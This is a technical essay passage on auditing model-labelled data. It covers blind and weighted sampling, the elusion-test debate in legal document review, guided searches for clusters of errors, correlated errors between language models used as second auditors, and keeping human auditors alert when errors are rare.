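On some tasks, experts disagree so much that an audit by one expert measures their disagreement more than the model's errors. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) considers a legal collection in which one expert judges every document and a second expert's judgements serve as the reference. The first expert would typically find about 65% of the documents that the second considers relevant, and the second would agree with about 65% of the first expert's choices.

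Anchoring on the model's label makes the measured error rate too low in an audit, as it does in a calibration set. Grossman and Cormack compare reviewers who know the earlier decision to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner. They argue that there is no limit to how wrong such reviewers' estimates can be. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, also treat independent judgements as necessary for a meaningful estimate. Auditors should therefore label items without seeing the model's label, in a queue that also contains deferred items, so that they can't infer from an item's presence that it was kept.

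### Checking some items more often than others

A team may want to spend more checks where it expects errors, such as just above the threshold. It then has to correct for the uneven sampling by giving each error a weight of one divided by the item's chance of being checked, the same correction that DeSalvo and colleagues use for requested answers:

estimated error rate = (sum of the weights of all errors found) / (number of kept items)

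The weights keep the estimate unbiased. With invented numbers for the 8,000 kept sentences:

| Confidence | Sentences | Checked | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the threshold | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Middle | 3,000 | 100 | 2 | 30 | 60 |
| Highest | 4,000 | 100 | 1 | 40 | 40 |

The estimate is 200 errors, or 2.5%. Dividing the 23 errors found by the 400 checks would give 5.8%, more than twice as much.

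The uneven sample estimates the overall error rate about as precisely as 400 random checks would, with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points in both cases. But it finds 23 errors instead of about ten and shows where they are. Every group still needs some checks, because the estimate leaves out errors in any group that has no chance of selection.

Sampling by subject helps with small groups that matter a lot. If 200 of the kept sentences are about drug doses, a random audit of 300 will include only seven or eight of them.

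### What lawyers learned from the elusion test

Lawyers have argued about audits of unseen items for over a decade. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other's requests, and a large case can involve millions of documents. Software ranks the documents, people review those likely to be relevant, and nobody reads the rest. An *elusion test* measures what share of a random sample of the unread documents is relevant. The unread documents correspond to kept items, and the share that is relevant, called elusion, corresponds to their error rate.

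*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, the size that gives a margin of error of 2 points with 95% confidence. But lawyers mostly want to know *recall*, the share of all relevant documents that the process found, and Grossman and Cormack point out that the margin for recall is several times larger. If 1% of the documents are relevant, a random sample of 2,400 contains only about 24 relevant ones, so an estimated recall of 80% has a margin of about 16 points.

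An elusion test also takes the reviewers' own decisions as correct. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, written by a consultant who advises plaintiffs' lawyers, illustrates the effect with a hypothetical case:

| Group of documents | Number | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 250,000 | 450 of 500 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 200 of 500 | 300,000 |
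| Nobody read | 4,000,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 80,000 |

The elusion test uses only the last row and counts all 250,000 documents that reviewers marked relevant as correct, so it estimates recall at 250,000 / 330,000 = 76%. Sampling all three groups gives an estimate of 225,000 / 605,000 = 37%.

Real cases can be nearly as bad. ACEDS cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which an elusion sample indicated 100% recall, while an expert's blind review of a random sample from the whole collection gave 64%. Reviewers had wrongly rejected the missing documents, and nothing relevant was left among the unread ones.

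Courts in two large American cases, over assaults on Uber passengers and over insulin prices, rejected plans to validate the review with an elusion sample alone and required samples from all three groups. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, recommends one sample across the full collection when a review combines several methods. Three of its five authors work for a company that sells review software. The opposing party may never see the results, though. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports a ruling that a defendant using generative AI for review did not have to disclose its elusion estimates.

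An audit of the kept items misses the mistakes that raters and experts make on the rest. To measure the accuracy of the finished collection, a team should sample from all of it and have people label the sample blind.

### Searching for clusters of errors

When errors are rare, it takes many random checks to find each one. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a guided search in 2016. It groups the items the model labelled with high confidence by similar features and confidence scores, then checks one item from each group. After that, it repeatedly picks a group and checks a random item from it, favouring groups that have produced many errors and groups it has hardly sampled.

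In Lakkaraju and colleagues' test with cats and dogs, the search checked few photographs from a group of white cats, which resembled the training photographs, and many of white chihuahuas and brown dogs. The method relies on errors occurring in clusters and on features that distinguish the clusters. The researchers note that without such features, no search can do better than blind checking.

Bansal and Weld objected in 2018 that the original method gives as much credit for finding the same kind of mistake again as for finding a new one, and they rewarded finding errors spread across the collection. Maurer and Bennette then showed that checking the least confident items first scored better by that measure on all four test datasets. Their search method gives more credit for errors made with higher confidence and penalises leaving parts of the collection far from any known error. It found overconfident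 errors more effectively than the earlier methods.

A team can also use the errors to improve the model. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) had people or a larger model guess why a small model had failed and write new training examples based on their guesses. Retraining cut confident errors by 22% with examples from the larger model and 16% with examples from people.

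A search can't estimate the error rate, because it targets items where errors are common. Suppose the 8,000 kept sentences contain 80 errors, 40 of them about one law that has changed. A search that discovers this topic might find 40 errors in 100 checks, although the true rate is 1%. Finding no errors is also weak evidence of a low error rate, because the rule of three requires a random sample. Weighting can't correct the estimate, because items outside the group chosen at each step have no chance of being selected.

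The two methods work well in sequence. A random audit of 300 sentences has about a 78% chance of including at least one of the 40 errors about the law, and a search among similar sentences can then find the others.

### A second model as the auditor

*Double Triangle Annotation* replaces the confidence score with agreement between models. Two models from different developers label each item. The system accepts the label if they agree, and a person decides if they don't. A second pair of models with its own human reviewer independently repeats the process, and an expert settles any differences between the two results.

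The project extracted names, addresses and consulting hours from French medical directories of 1887 to 1906. On a test page with 380 fields, single models got between 4.4% and 14.1% of the words wrong, compared with 0.3% for the whole system. By the paper's formula, independent mistakes would leave about one error in 27,000 fields, but two errors remained on this page, and both were misreadings shared by several models. Several models missed a faint accent in one name, and three of the four read a hyphen in another as an extra letter.

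The project also checked 60 random fields on which models agreed and found no errors. By the rule of three, this shows only that the error rate was below 5%. Each pair of models agreed on roughly 11,000 fields, so there could have been up to about 550 errors per pair before the comparison between pairs.

Larger studies confirm that models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers) and 42% on another (13% if random). Part of this overlap is unsurprising, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

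*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on 568 questions. Labelling errors are probably less correlated than this, because in forecasting a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

The most relevant figures come from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who had models choose the better of two answers. They express shared errors as an effective number of judges:

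effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between errors)

Five small open models, each run with two kinds of prompt, served as ten judges. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

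These figures indicate how well a second model would work as an auditor. Suppose two such models are each wrong on 8% of the 8,000 kept sentences. Both are wrong on about 8% × 8% × 7.7 = 4.9%, so the second model repeats roughly six in ten of the first model's errors. Using a small open model with 66% accuracy reduces the overlap, since Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between leading and small open models. But it also raises many more false alarms:

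| Second model | Disagreements to check | Real errors among them | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 490 | 245 | 395 |
| A small open model | 2,780 | 350 | 290 |

When another leading model disagrees with a kept label, the label is wrong half the time, compared with one in twelve labels checked at random. Disagreement is therefore an excellent way to choose items for people to check. But nearly 400 errors remain among the labels the other model agrees with, so its agreement is poor evidence that those labels are right.

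The overlap may be even greater among the high-confidence items that are kept. Rao and Callison-Burch found that language models repeated Jev's errors most often in the highest confidence band, on all seven sets of items rated on a scale. A second model's estimate of overall accuracy is also misleading. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates weaker models because it marks the errors they share with it as correct.

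### Keeping auditors alert

People miss more errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched pictures for a target. The share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30% when targets appeared in 1% of the pictures instead of 50%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of real targets well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

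If people auditing labels also miss 30% of errors, 300 clean checks support only the claim that the error rate is below 1.4%, because the bound becomes 3 / (300 × 0.7). Checking a label differs from searching a picture, so the real miss rate could be higher or lower. Pesenti and colleagues' galaxy experiment points to the opposite risk, false alarms after a long run of identical answers.

The usual remedy is to plant items with known answers and tell auditors afterwards whether they were right. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses. The only one that worked interrupted the normal task with bursts of frequent targets and feedback, but it also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) spread planted targets through the task, which also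 reduced misses, mainly for the type of target they planted most often.

The team should therefore vary the planted errors, and real errors from earlier audits are a good source. Planted errors also measure how many errors auditors miss. If auditors catch 40 of 50, the team can divide the measured error rate by 0.8 to correct for the misses, though real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. Planted correct labels measure false alarms in the same way. The team must leave all planted items out of the error count.

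### Acting on the result

An audit by confidence level shows whether a stricter threshold would help. In the example with 400 checks, the 1,000 sentences just above the threshold have an estimated error rate of 10%. If assisted raters are wrong on 4% of them, sending them all to raters costs $500 and avoids about 60 errors, or roughly $8 per error avoided. That is well worth it when an error costs $40.

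The remaining 7,000 sentences would have an estimated error rate of 1.4%. But that estimate is based on three errors in 200 checks, and the team chose the new threshold after seeing those checks. To show that the rate is below a 2% limit, the team needs a new random sample. If the true rate is 1.4%, about 1,500 checks would give only an even chance of showing this, and at $10 each they would cost far more than the routed labels. The team could reasonably accept a looser limit.

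A stricter threshold doesn't help if errors are equally common at every confidence level. Rao and Callison-Burch found this with Jev on essays by language learners. If the errors share a subject, the router should defer every item on that subject, whatever its confidence score. If the team can't find anything the errors have in common, people have to label every item in the task.

The point at which to stop automatic labelling follows from the cost-minimising rule. In the worked example, raters are wrong on 4% of easy sentences and charge $0.50. The model is therefore the better choice only while its error rate on them is below

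4% + $0.50 / $40 = 5.25%

A team could decide in advance to stop the system if 300 random checks find 16 or more errors, which is just over 5.25%. This rule stops the system about 97% of the time if the true error rate is 8%, and almost never if it is 1%. The checks cost $3,000, while moving the easy sentences to raters at an 8% error rate saves about $8,800.

Stopping protects only new items. The labels the model has produced since the last satisfactory audit probably have the same problem, so the team should either mark them as unreliable or have people recheck them.
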